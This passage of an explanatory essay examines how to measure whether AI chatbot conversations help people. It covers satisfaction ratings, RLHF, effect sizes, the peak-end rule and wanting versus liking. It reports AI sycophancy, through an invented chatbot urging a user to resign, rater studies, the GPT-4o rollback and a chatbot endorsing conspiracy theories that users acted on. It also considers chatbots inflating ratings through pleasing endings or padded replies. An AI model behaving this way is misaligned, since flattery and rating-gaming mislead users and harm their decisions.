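# Momentary satisfaction and reflective endorsement as measures of AI benefit

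## What it means for an AI conversation to help someone

Companies that run AI chatbots usually ask people to rate a reply or conversation while it is still on the screen. Developers use these ratings to compare AI systems and to train new ones to give more of the kind of reply people rated highly. Both uses assume that a person who likes a conversation has probably benefited from it. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by following up with people later, measuring what happened to them, and comparing them with people who had no AI to ask. The results depend a good deal on which measure the researcher chooses.

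In an invented case, Ruth keeps the accounts at a furniture company. In March she tells a chatbot that her manager takes credit for her work, that she has five months of savings and that she is thinking of resigning. The chatbot praises her clear thinking, agrees that she has outgrown the job and drafts a resignation letter. She rates the reply five out of five and hands in the letter that Friday. By September, after eleven weeks out of work, she has a new job that pays 8 per cent less, and she is sleeping properly for the first time in two years.

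Ruth's five out of five measures momentary satisfaction, which is how much a person likes an AI reply or conversation during it or as it ends. The rating is good evidence of how she felt about the conversation that evening in March. The pay cut, the eleven weeks and the sleep are downstream outcomes if they happened because of the conversation, and a researcher can measure them without asking what Ruth thinks of the chatbot. Reflective endorsement is her judgement, after time, thought and relevant information, that the interaction was good for her. Regret is a later judgement that she would have done better to choose differently.

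Ruth's view of her decision to leave can differ from her view of the conversation. She may be glad she left and still think poorly of the conversation because the reply never raised the bonus that fell due in April. Or she may regret leaving and still endorse the conversation, if it laid out the risks fairly and she took one that went badly. Some researchers also collect a hindsight rating by asking the original question again after the rater has seen what followed. Ruth would then know more than she did in March, but nobody would have asked her to think hard about it.

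*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated shop to show how much a shopper's rating can differ from the outcome. The shopper rates the chatbot's service from 1 to 5. Separately, the researchers score the purchase as −1 if the product lacks the feature the shopper needed, 0 if the shopper buys nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who needs an 8K television and buys one that the chatbot wrongly described as 8K can rate the service 5, even though the purchase scores −1.

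| Measure | What the researcher asks | When | Of whom | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary satisfaction | Did you like this reply? Which of these two is better? | During the conversation or as it ends | The user, or a paid rater standing in for one | Rude, confusing or visibly wrong replies; whether the person felt understood | Errors the person cannot spot; everything that happens afterwards |
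| Reflective endorsement | Knowing what you know now, was that conversation good for you? | Weeks or months later, after time to think | The user | Slow benefits and harms; whether the help suited what the person cares about | Effects the person never noticed; the views of people who do not reply |
| Regret | Would you have done better to choose otherwise? | Once consequences begin to show | The user | Choices the person now thinks mistaken | Harm the person has not recognised; the difference between a bad choice and bad luck |
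| Downstream outcome | Nothing about the AI: pay, test scores, symptoms, hours of sleep | At a date fixed beforehand, or continuously | Records and tests, or the user reporting on their own life | Changes in life or work, noticed or not | Whether the person values the change; whether the AI caused it, unless there is a comparison group |

### How a rating becomes a training signal

The simplest rating is a thumb up or down beside a reply, but few people give one. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks, and found thumbs on about 200 of some 36,000 conversational turns, or 0.6 per cent. The people who do vote may also be unusual. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied votes on the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, warns that such data may over-represent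 conversations that went wrong.

A numerical score requires slightly more from the rater. On the five-point scale that Lambert (2025) gives as an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and a 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Developers most often train on comparisons, though. *compar:IA* (2026) describes how a comparison works on the French government's website of the same name. A visitor types any question, two unnamed language models answer side by side, and the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the model they prefer. The site then reveals the models' names.

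Comparisons are so useful to developers because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. But a vote only ranks the answers shown, and as Lambert points out, the winner may still be wrong. If Ruth had chosen between two replies that both urged her to resign, her vote would have recorded only which one put it better.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, means training a model to produce replies that human raters prefer. Lambert sets out the standard recipe, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, established with a model named InstructGPT in 2022. Developers begin with a language model that can only continue a piece of text, and they train it on examples of questions and good answers until it reliably answers questions. Next they gather comparisons from raters and use them to train a reward model, which is usually a modified copy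 of the language model. The reward model takes in a question and a reply and puts out a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until they predict the raters' votes, commonly by a formula known as Bradley–Terry:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. A has a 50 per cent chance of winning if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if it leads by one point, and 88 per cent if it leads by two. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scale has no natural zero, and no score marks the boundary between a reply that helped and one that did harm.

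Once the reward model is in place, the developers no longer need a person to judge every reply. The language model writes batches of replies to a set of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's internal settings to make high-scoring replies more likely. The developers repeat this process many times. Current systems also use other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and agreement with the company's written rules alongside whether users like the answers.

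Ruth's five out of five would enter this process in March, and no later step would revise it in September. Often the rater has no job to resign from, as Ruth did, and never lives with the results of the advice. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, describe a widely used Anthropic dataset, HH-RLHF, in which paid crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves.

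The best-known worry about such training is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when this is not warranted. If Ruth's manager really does take credit for her work, a reply that accepts this is correct, but one evening's account is weaker support for declaring that she has outgrown her job. People tend to like being agreed with. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and trusted the sycophantic model more. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT‑4o model days after release because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight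 to long-term user satisfaction.

### Compared with what?

Suppose Ruth had nobody else to ask, and without the chatbot would have spent another year lying awake. Then the conversation probably did her good, even with the pay cut. Now suppose she would otherwise have called an old friend in the same trade, who would have told her to collect the April bonus and find a new job before leaving the old one. Her rating and her situation in September are the same in both cases, but in the second the reply cost her a bonus and eleven weeks' wages. Benefit is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI or with a different one. Her rating of five out of five contains no information about the friend's advice. A paired comparison does include an alternative, but only another AI reply.

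In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the Substack author benmtappin argues that whether a chatbot appears to help or harm people, and by how much, can depend on what they would otherwise have done. He cites an experiment in which people who spent 15 minutes talking with the language model GPT‑3 or with an anonymous stranger online became less lonely by about the same amount, while those who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not. So the chatbot reduced loneliness compared with watching videos, but made no visible difference compared with talking to a stranger. The study had no group who spent the time with friends or family, and the chatbot might have looked harmful by that comparison.

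### Randomised trials and the size of an effect

Nobody can observe both what happens to Ruth if she asks the chatbot and what happens if she doesn't. Comparing people who consult chatbots with people who don't is a poor substitute, since someone who asks an AI about resigning is probably unhappier at work to begin with. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, including in ways researchers can't measure. A later difference between them then comes from either the treatment or chance, and statistics can put limits on how much chance is likely to contribute.

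Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran two such trials with four versions of one chatbot, which differed only in their standing instructions. One version put accuracy first, one was gently supportive, one agreed with the user even when that meant being inaccurate, and one had no special instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 to revise their own emails using feedback from one. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Yet the quality of the finished emails, as graded by a separate AI model, did not differ significantly between versions.

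How much we can conclude from "did not differ significantly" depends on effect size. Researchers often state an effect in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. To calculate the effect, they subtract the control group's average from the treated group's and divide by the standard deviation. If people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation is 2, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.2 of a point. If the scores also follow a bell curve, that effect would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 54th percentile. A randomly chosen treated person would score higher than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a treatment with no effect.

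That is a small effect, and one person would be unlikely to notice it. The average would be the same if everyone gained 0.2 of a point or if one person in ten gained 2 points and the rest gained nothing. Small effects also require large samples to detect. By the usual conventions (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real effect), a simple two-group comparison needs about 1,570 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Splitting 198 people evenly into four groups gives about 50 in each, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. The email result is therefore compatible with a modest difference in either direction. Careful studies report a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and a wide interval around zero means that the result is inconclusive.

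A trial also faces the problem of the counterfactual, because it measures benefit relative to a control group. benmtappin cites Therabot, a therapy chatbot that improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders over four weeks compared with a group on a waiting list. Knowing that they are waiting for treatment may make people feel worse, so the chatbot could have shown a smaller benefit if it had been compared with a human therapist or a support group.

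### The case for each kind of evidence

Immediate ratings have several advantages. They cost almost nothing to collect, and a popular chatbot gathers a great many even when users rate only 0.6 per cent of turns. People also have the response in front of them when they rate it. Many requests have no lasting effects, so if someone asks for a spreadsheet formula and it works, liking the answer and being helped by it are nearly the same thing. Even after its own failure, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

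Raters also reward agreement less freely than the worry about sycophancy suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three large preference datasets by how far they agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent; the rest were ties. In Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. Raters often favoured agreement most when the user was right, so they frequently had a good reason to reward it. But when users of the public voting site Chatbot Arena made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favour of the more agreeable reply reached 23.4 points. Ruth's complaint about her manager, if mistaken, would be a claim of this kind.

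Later judgements can take in what an immediate rating cannot, but they are slow and scarce. A developer who wanted Ruth's considered view would have to wait six months, find her again and hope that she answered, by which time a newer model would probably have replaced the one she used. She would also be judging from memory, which is not an exact record of the experience. People can also stay wrong for a long time. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed and had acted on them, in some cases ending relationships. Most still expressed belief and no regret. By contrast, users who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the AI often regretted it at once, and the thumbs-up rate for conversations of that kind was well below average, so the immediate ratings did reflect the harm in those cases.

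Luck also distorts the later view. If the furniture company had gone bankrupt in July, Ruth would think her resignation was shrewd, and perhaps that the chatbot was wise, even though nothing in the March conversation was relevant to the company's finances.

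## Feeling during an experience and judging it afterwards

Ruth's memory could mislead her as easily as luck could. In September she is judging a conversation from March, and she remembers only some of it. Psychologists studied this kind of judgement long before chatbots existed. They mostly used films, cold water and medical procedures, because they could record how people felt from minute to minute during these experiences and compare that with what people said afterwards.

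### Three meanings of utility

Economists call the value of something to a person its utility. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, understood utility in terms of pleasure and pain. Later economists doubted that anyone could measure pleasure, so they inferred utility from people's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argue that researchers can measure both kinds of utility and that the two sometimes differ. Decision utility is the value of an option inferred from people's choices. Experienced utility is the quality of an experience moment by moment, added up over its duration. Remembered utility is how good or bad the whole experience seems when the person looks back on it.

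They illustrate the difference with a man who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other shocks him when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses either toaster without preference. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that the shocks don't bother him.

Returning to a chatbot the next day is a choice, and so is voting for one of two replies. Neither choice shows how the person felt during the conversation. People also sometimes want things they don't much enjoy, which makes choices even harder to interpret. To measure experienced utility, a researcher would have to ask users repeatedly during the conversation how they feel.

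### Adding up the moments

If u(t) is how good a person feels at time t, and the experience lasts from time 0 to time T, then:

total experienced utility = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

If the person gives one rating a minute, this is simply the sum of the ratings.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin work out what a researcher must assume to use this formula. The scale needs a true zero, where the person feels neither good nor bad, so that neutral time adds nothing to the total. Improving one moment must never make the whole experience worse. And replacing one part of an experience with a better part must improve the whole, whatever comes before or after. The last assumption isn't true of activities, since a strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. It is more plausible for feelings, if the person's ratings during the walk already reflect the tiredness from the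 tennis.

Even then, the researcher can't add up the raw ratings, because someone who answers 8 may not feel twice as good as when she answers 4. Adding them requires the further assumption that each step on the scale marks the same difference in feeling. The formula also ignores when a minute occurs, so a good one counts the same at the beginning of a conversation as at the end, and the same next year as today.

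### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

The formula implies that extra pain always makes an experience worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) thought this had the force of a logical principle, but found that people don't judge their experiences that way. Their participants watched 16 short films without plots. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes. During each film, viewers moved a knob to show how they felt, and afterwards they rated the whole film.

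Those overall ratings were close to the average of the feeling at the most intense moment and the feeling at the end, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. The correlation between this average and the overall rating, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers had allowed for the peak-end average, the length of a film had almost no relationship with its rating (0.06 and −0.02), which psychologists call duration neglect.

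To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a user rates each minute of two ten-minute chatbot conversations from 0 to 10. Conversation A is steadily useful and scores 6 throughout. In conversation B, the chatbot misunderstands the question for nine minutes, which score 3 each, then writes something the user loves in the last minute, which scores 9.

| Conversation | Minutes 1 to 9 | Minute 10 | Total if 0 is neutral | Total if 5 is neutral | Peak-end average |
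|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 each | 6 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 3 each | 9 | 36 | −14 | 9 |

The user enjoyed A more in nine of the ten minutes, but under the peak-end rule she would remember B as much better. A has the higher total wherever we put the neutral point. With 0 as neutral and the 3s and 6s taken at face value, B would have the higher total only if its last minute, rated 9, were worth more than 33 points.

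The neutral point matters more when conversations differ in length. Suppose A had gone on for another ten minutes at a score of 4. If 0 is neutral, the extra time raises the total from 60 to 100, but if 5 is neutral, it lowers the total from 10 to 0. A score out of five usually leaves the neutral point undefined, so we can't tell from it whether the extra time in a longer conversation raised or lowered the user's total.

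### Choosing the longer pain

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people would act on this kind of memory. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in 14°C water, which is moderately painful, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter warmed the water to about 15°C without telling them. Those last 30 seconds were still unpleasant, though less so for most of the students. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one. Each student then chose which trial to repeat.

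The long trial included all the pain of the short one and then added more, yet 22 of the 32 students (69 per cent) chose it. During both trials, the students used a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with only five of the other 11, for whom the ending was hardly any better. The researchers wondered whether using the dial had drawn attention to the worst and last moments, so they repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 people still chose the long trial.

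Six students thought that the long trial had been the shorter one, and nine noticed no difference. But these judgements had little to do with which trial they chose. They usually chose the trial that they remembered as easier, and on average they rated the long trial as causing less discomfort overall, which can't have been right. One student compared the two durations after choosing and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

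Kahneman and colleagues call the preference a mistake. They doubt that any of these students would have refused a dry towel after 60 seconds to keep a hand in slowly warming water. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin mention unpublished experiments that support this view. When people chose between descriptions of a long trial and a short one, they almost always chose the short one. When they judged such descriptions one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule.

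### The colonoscopy studies

Donald Redelmeier, a medical researcher in Toronto, and Kahneman looked for the same pattern in hospital patients. In their 1996 study, 154 people rated their pain every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy and judged the whole procedure afterwards. Some procedures took 4 minutes and others more than an hour. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that patients' later ratings of total pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure. The doctors who performed the procedures made the same error when they judged their patients' overall discomfort.

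These correlations don't prove that a gentler ending causes a milder memory, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested this in *Memories of colonoscopy*, a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. Staff opened each patient's assignment envelope only when the instrument had gone as far as it would go, so they could not treat the two groups differently before then. They never told patients which group they were in.

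Patients in the extended group rated their pain in the last three minutes at 1.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.5 in the standard group. Afterwards they rated the total discomfort of the procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9. This second difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is modest but twice the small effect on life satisfaction described in the previous section. Some of it may be luck, because the extended group also reported slightly less pain at the beginning (3.4 against 3.7) and in the middle (3.6 against 3.8), which the change to the ending can't have caused.

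The researchers hoped that a better memory of the procedure would make people more willing to come back, since repeat examinations can catch cancer early. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53 per cent of the extended group returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and any abnormal findings, the odds of returning were 41 per cent higher in the extended group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 96 per cent. This is weak evidence that the gentler ending changed what patients did, because the result depends on the adjustment and the interval almost includes zero.

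Another result from the trial fits the peak-end rule less well. Patients' ratings of total discomfort correlated more strongly with their average pain throughout the procedure (0.56) than with their worst pain (0.44) or their pain in the last three minutes (0.33). The correlation with duration was again very low (0.10).

### How strong the effect looks now

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines 174 results from many studies. The correlation between the peak-end average and people's later judgements was 0.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). The duration of the experience had essentially no effect on those judgements. But the average over the whole experience predicted them about as well as the peak-end average did.

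People who feel good on average also tend to have higher peaks and better endings, which is a problem for the peak-end rule. In earlier studies reviewed in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025), average feeling correlated with peaks at 0.79 to 0.84 and with endings at 0.60 to 0.69. A peak could therefore predict how someone remembers an experience very well even if the person gave it no special weight. When researchers controlled for the average, some found an effect of only the peak or only the ending, and others found neither. Many of these studies had fewer than 80 participants, though, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Some laboratory evidence also suggests that endings get no extra weight merely because they come last, and that other processes produce the peak-end pattern.

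Scharbert and colleagues ran a much larger test. They asked 1,889 people, mostly in Germany and the rest in Poland, to report how they felt at four or five random times a day for four weeks, and collected 131,575 reports. At the end, the participants judged their well-being as a whole. Peaks and endings had a disproportionate influence on these judgements, even after the researchers allowed for how people felt on average. The size of the influence depended on the wording of the question, and a person's best or last week mattered more than a single moment.

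Duration neglect has therefore held up well. The peak-end rule now looks more like an adjustment to the average than a replacement for it, and this affects which of the invented conversations a user would prefer. A averages 6 and B averages 3.6, so a user whose memory followed the average would prefer A. If her memory combined the average with the peak-end average, she would prefer B only if the peak-end average had more than about 44 per cent of the weight.

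### Ratings of AI conversations are memories too

A rating at the end of a conversation is a judgement from memory, just as one made six months later is. The students in the cold-water experiment chose within minutes of the second trial, and the colonoscopy patients gave their ratings once the sedation had worn off, but both groups were still looking back on the experience. Ruth was too when she gave the chatbot five out of five. She had just read a well-written resignation letter, and her pleasure in it may have affected her rating more than anything else the chatbot told her. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each reply would be closer to a moment-by-moment measure, but few people give one.

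A chatbot could therefore raise its scores by ending conversations well, without being more useful along the way. Vestergaard, a researcher whose experiments found that happy endings bias later choices, makes a similar point about politicians in Medical Xpress' *'Happy ending effect' can bias future decisions, say scientists* (2020). He says politicians seeking re-election try to look strong towards the end of their term, and voters may forget their earlier failures. He advises stopping to think before relying on an intuitive judgement.

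Waiting is not enough to correct a distorted impression, however. Redelmeier and Kahneman asked their colonoscopy patients for a second judgement a month after the procedure, and the pain at the worst and last moments still predicted it. If Ruth's impression of the conversation was distorted in March, she may well have the same impression in September. What she has since learned about her job and her savings makes her later judgement better evidence about the consequences of the advice, but not about what the conversation was like.

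Changing how researchers ask may help. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest asking people separately how long an experience lasted and how good it was on average, and then combining the two answers. Ruth could also reread the conversation before judging it, which a colonoscopy patient can't do. She would see exactly what the chatbot wrote, including anything she had forgotten, but she might not remember how she felt when she first read it.

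These numbers may not apply to chatbots. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin point out that the laboratory episodes in their evidence were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. Someone talking to a chatbot asks questions, changes direction and may be annoyed and grateful within the same minute.

### Why a memory can differ from the sum without being wrong

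So far, the sum of the moments has counted as the correct answer and any memory that departs from it as an error. Many people would reject that standard because they care about how things turn out and whether an effort was worth it. They may be right to value a difficult conversation that ended in understanding above a pleasant one that led nowhere. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say that the sum applies only where someone has already decided that pleasure and pain are what matter, and that this is not true of everything people do.

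People judge whole lives in a similar way. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001), participants rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly as better than the same life with some extra, mildly pleasant years. They also rated a terrible life as better if it continued for some years that were bad but less terrible. Both ratings contradict what we would get by adding up how good or bad each year was. People may value the shape of a life as well as its contents, or they may be neglecting duration again, as they do when they judge descriptions of pain one at a time. One way to find out would be to show someone both versions side by side. If she kept her preference, it would be hard to attribute it to inattention.

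Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin count an event and the later enjoyment of remembering it as one extended experience. Their example is a safari in Kenya followed by evenings of showing slides and telling stories. If someone enjoys remembering a trip for twenty years, that enjoyment is part of the total, and a flattering memory makes the total larger. This doesn't justify the cold-water choice, because the students gave no sign that they were accepting extra pain to have a nicer memory.

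This disagreement is a practical problem for doctors. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether they should prolong a procedure if the patient will suffer more but judge the whole episode less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma. Kahneman and colleagues are less sure. They expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for the sake of a better memory, but that most who had been through both versions would probably ask for the longer one again. We normally trust people who have tried both options over people who have only heard them described, but here the experience also produces the error.

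The same uncertainty applies to the user who prefers conversation B. If the chatbot finally solved her problem in the tenth minute, she has a good reason to value B more, which the sum of her ratings doesn't reflect. If it only told her how perceptive her questions had been, she is giving a lot of weight to one minute of flattery when she looks back. Her ratings would be the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to find out what the chatbot wrote in that minute and whether it helped her.

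## Wanting something without liking it

The user who prefers conversation B enjoyed its last minute, but people also keep returning to things that give them little pleasure. Nicotine isn't strongly pleasurable, yet many smokers find it very hard to quit. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge explain such cases by separating wanting, the drive to seek something, from liking, the pleasure it gives. If they are right, counting how often people return to a chatbot measures something different from asking whether they enjoyed it.

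### How researchers separated the two

In the 1980s, most researchers believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If dopamine produced pleasure, a rat without it would stop licking its lips at sugar.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two areas of rats' brains involved in reward. Afterwards the rats never chose to eat, drink or pursue any other reward, but they still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue or eat more food without making them show more signs of liking it.

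The first rats had lost what Robinson and Berridge call incentive salience, the pull that a reward, or a cue that predicts it, has on attention and behaviour. It differs from an ordinary conscious desire, and people may not notice it. In one study, cocaine users could press a button that delivered salt water or one that delivered a dose of cocaine too small for them to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

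Rats can even want something painful. After touching an electrified rod once or twice, a rat normally avoids it. Researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region that can activate the wanting system, while rats encountered the rod. These rats kept returning to touch it and even climbed over a barrier to reach it.

Researchers can't do most of these experiments on people, but the human evidence supports the same conclusion. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes even when they feel little motivation to seek rewards.

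### From drugs to apps

Robinson and Berridge first applied this distinction to drug addiction in 1993. They argue that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. This change can last for years, so a familiar bar or a friend's lighter can trigger a strong urge long after withdrawal has ended. The drug need not become less enjoyable. One study followed drinkers for ten years and found that those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

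Robinson and Berridge believe most of their field now accepts that dopamine's main role in reward is wanting, though the theory is their own. There are more competing explanations for addiction. Some researchers think that people with addictions are mainly trying to escape withdrawal and distress, and others emphasise habit or poor impulse control. The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* accepts that dopamine can separate wanting from liking, but holds that we normally want things because they are rewarding. On this view, when wanting and liking do separate, it is often because something such as an experiment or an addictive drug has interfered with the dopamine system. Someone who keeps opening an app she doesn't enjoy would then be unusual.

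It is much less certain whether the theory applies to apps. Some people with Parkinson's disease develop strong urges to gamble, shop or use the internet when they take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, so the dopamine system can drive behaviour that involves no addictive drug. Robinson and Berridge also cite brain scans showing strong reactions to the relevant cues in compulsive gamblers, binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive sexual behaviour. None of this is evidence that an ordinary app or chatbot changes the brain in the same way.

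Behaviour alone also can't show that people want something without liking it. In *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience*, Bonometti, Ruiz and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict how long and how intensely people would play video games, and used it to estimate incentive salience. They left out liking, partly because it is hard to measure outside a laboratory. But people may play for hours because they love the game, so a study has to measure both wanting and liking to show that they have diverged. A trial described later measured both and found that they diverged among AI users.

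### Returning, enjoying and benefiting

Suppose during her eleven weeks out of work, Ruth asks the chatbot almost every night whether she was right to resign. It reassures her, she feels better for a few minutes, and she usually rates the conversation three out of five. Her visits suggest that she wants these conversations, and her ratings suggest that she likes them only moderately. We can't tell from either whether she would have slept better or found work sooner without the conversations.

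One night she asks it to criticise her CV instead. She finds the reply unpleasant, rates it two and stays away for a week, but she corrects the CV, and the next employer she writes to invites her to an interview. If the corrections led to the invitation, the conversation that helped her most was the one she liked least and that left her least eager to return.

Visits are an imperfect measure even of wanting. Ruth might use the chatbot because her employer requires it, or because she has calmly decided that it saves her time. Decision utility doesn't distinguish these choices from ones driven by wanting, so we need to know what led to a choice to interpret it.

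### A model of staying too long

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. She may love the chips and want the host to refill the bowl, or she may be hoping, even while she eats, that the host will take it away. Refilling the bowl would be a safer choice if she had emptied a bowl of salad instead.

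Their model applies this to someone looking through a series of posts or videos. It divides the user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a deliberate self, which thinks ahead. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, knowing the user may have trouble leaving. The model counts only the deliberate self's gains and losses as the user's welfare.

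Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could have done elsewhere in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A visit has two stages. The first lasts until the deliberate self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. In the second, she would like to leave, but she stays for as long as the items keep appealing to her impulsive self. She sees at least one unwanted item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which adds up to an average of p/(1 − p). Each unwanted item costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and loses the time. Therefore:

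expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected welfare is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both numbers are zero.

In this invented example, W is 1 and a platform tries four changes to its content:

| Version | v | q | p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
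| Holds her interest longer | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Holds her interest longer, but each item is worth less | 1.3 | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Harder to stop | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder to stop, but each item is worth more | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.0 |

(The value 0.83 stands for five sixths.)

Every change makes the average visit one item longer. Two make the user better off and two make her worse off, but a platform can't distinguish them by measuring only visit length.

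Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content with the longest visits can be worse for users than other available content for only two reasons. Either it is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. A chatbot that spreads a simple answer over six replies would have the same problem, even if the user never felt tempted to continue.

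Suppose the platform keeps making the original content harder to stop and changes nothing else. Visits become longer until p reaches about 0.71, when the average visit lasts 7.5 items and the user's expected welfare is zero. If p rises any further, she stops opening the app, and the platform's measure of success, which had been improving steadily, collapses.

To detect the problem earlier, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to stay and comparing their answers with how long they stayed. In both of the harder-to-stop versions, the user sees one unwanted item out of six. Yet one of these versions gives her the highest welfare in the table, because its better content more than makes up for the wasted time. Someone who never opens the app spends no unwanted time on it. Minimizing regret would therefore be a poor goal, although regret can still be a sign that content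 is hard to stop.

They also suggest counting how many people visit. If visits become longer while fewer people come, the content has probably become more moreish. This works only if the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. Incentive salience is a reason to doubt that, since a notification might trigger the urge to open the app before the person has thought about whether she wants to.

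The model also fits chatbots less well than feeds. It treats each item as independent of the last, but a chatbot's reply depends on the conversation so far. A chatbot user also usually has to type something to continue. In an extended version of the model, having to choose the next item interrupts the impulsive self, though previews of what comes next can recapture its attention. Suggested follow-up questions might work like previews.

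### How much use would people rather avoid?

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure this for social media. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day in total. The researchers say someone has a self-control problem if she uses these apps more today than she would have chosen in advance.

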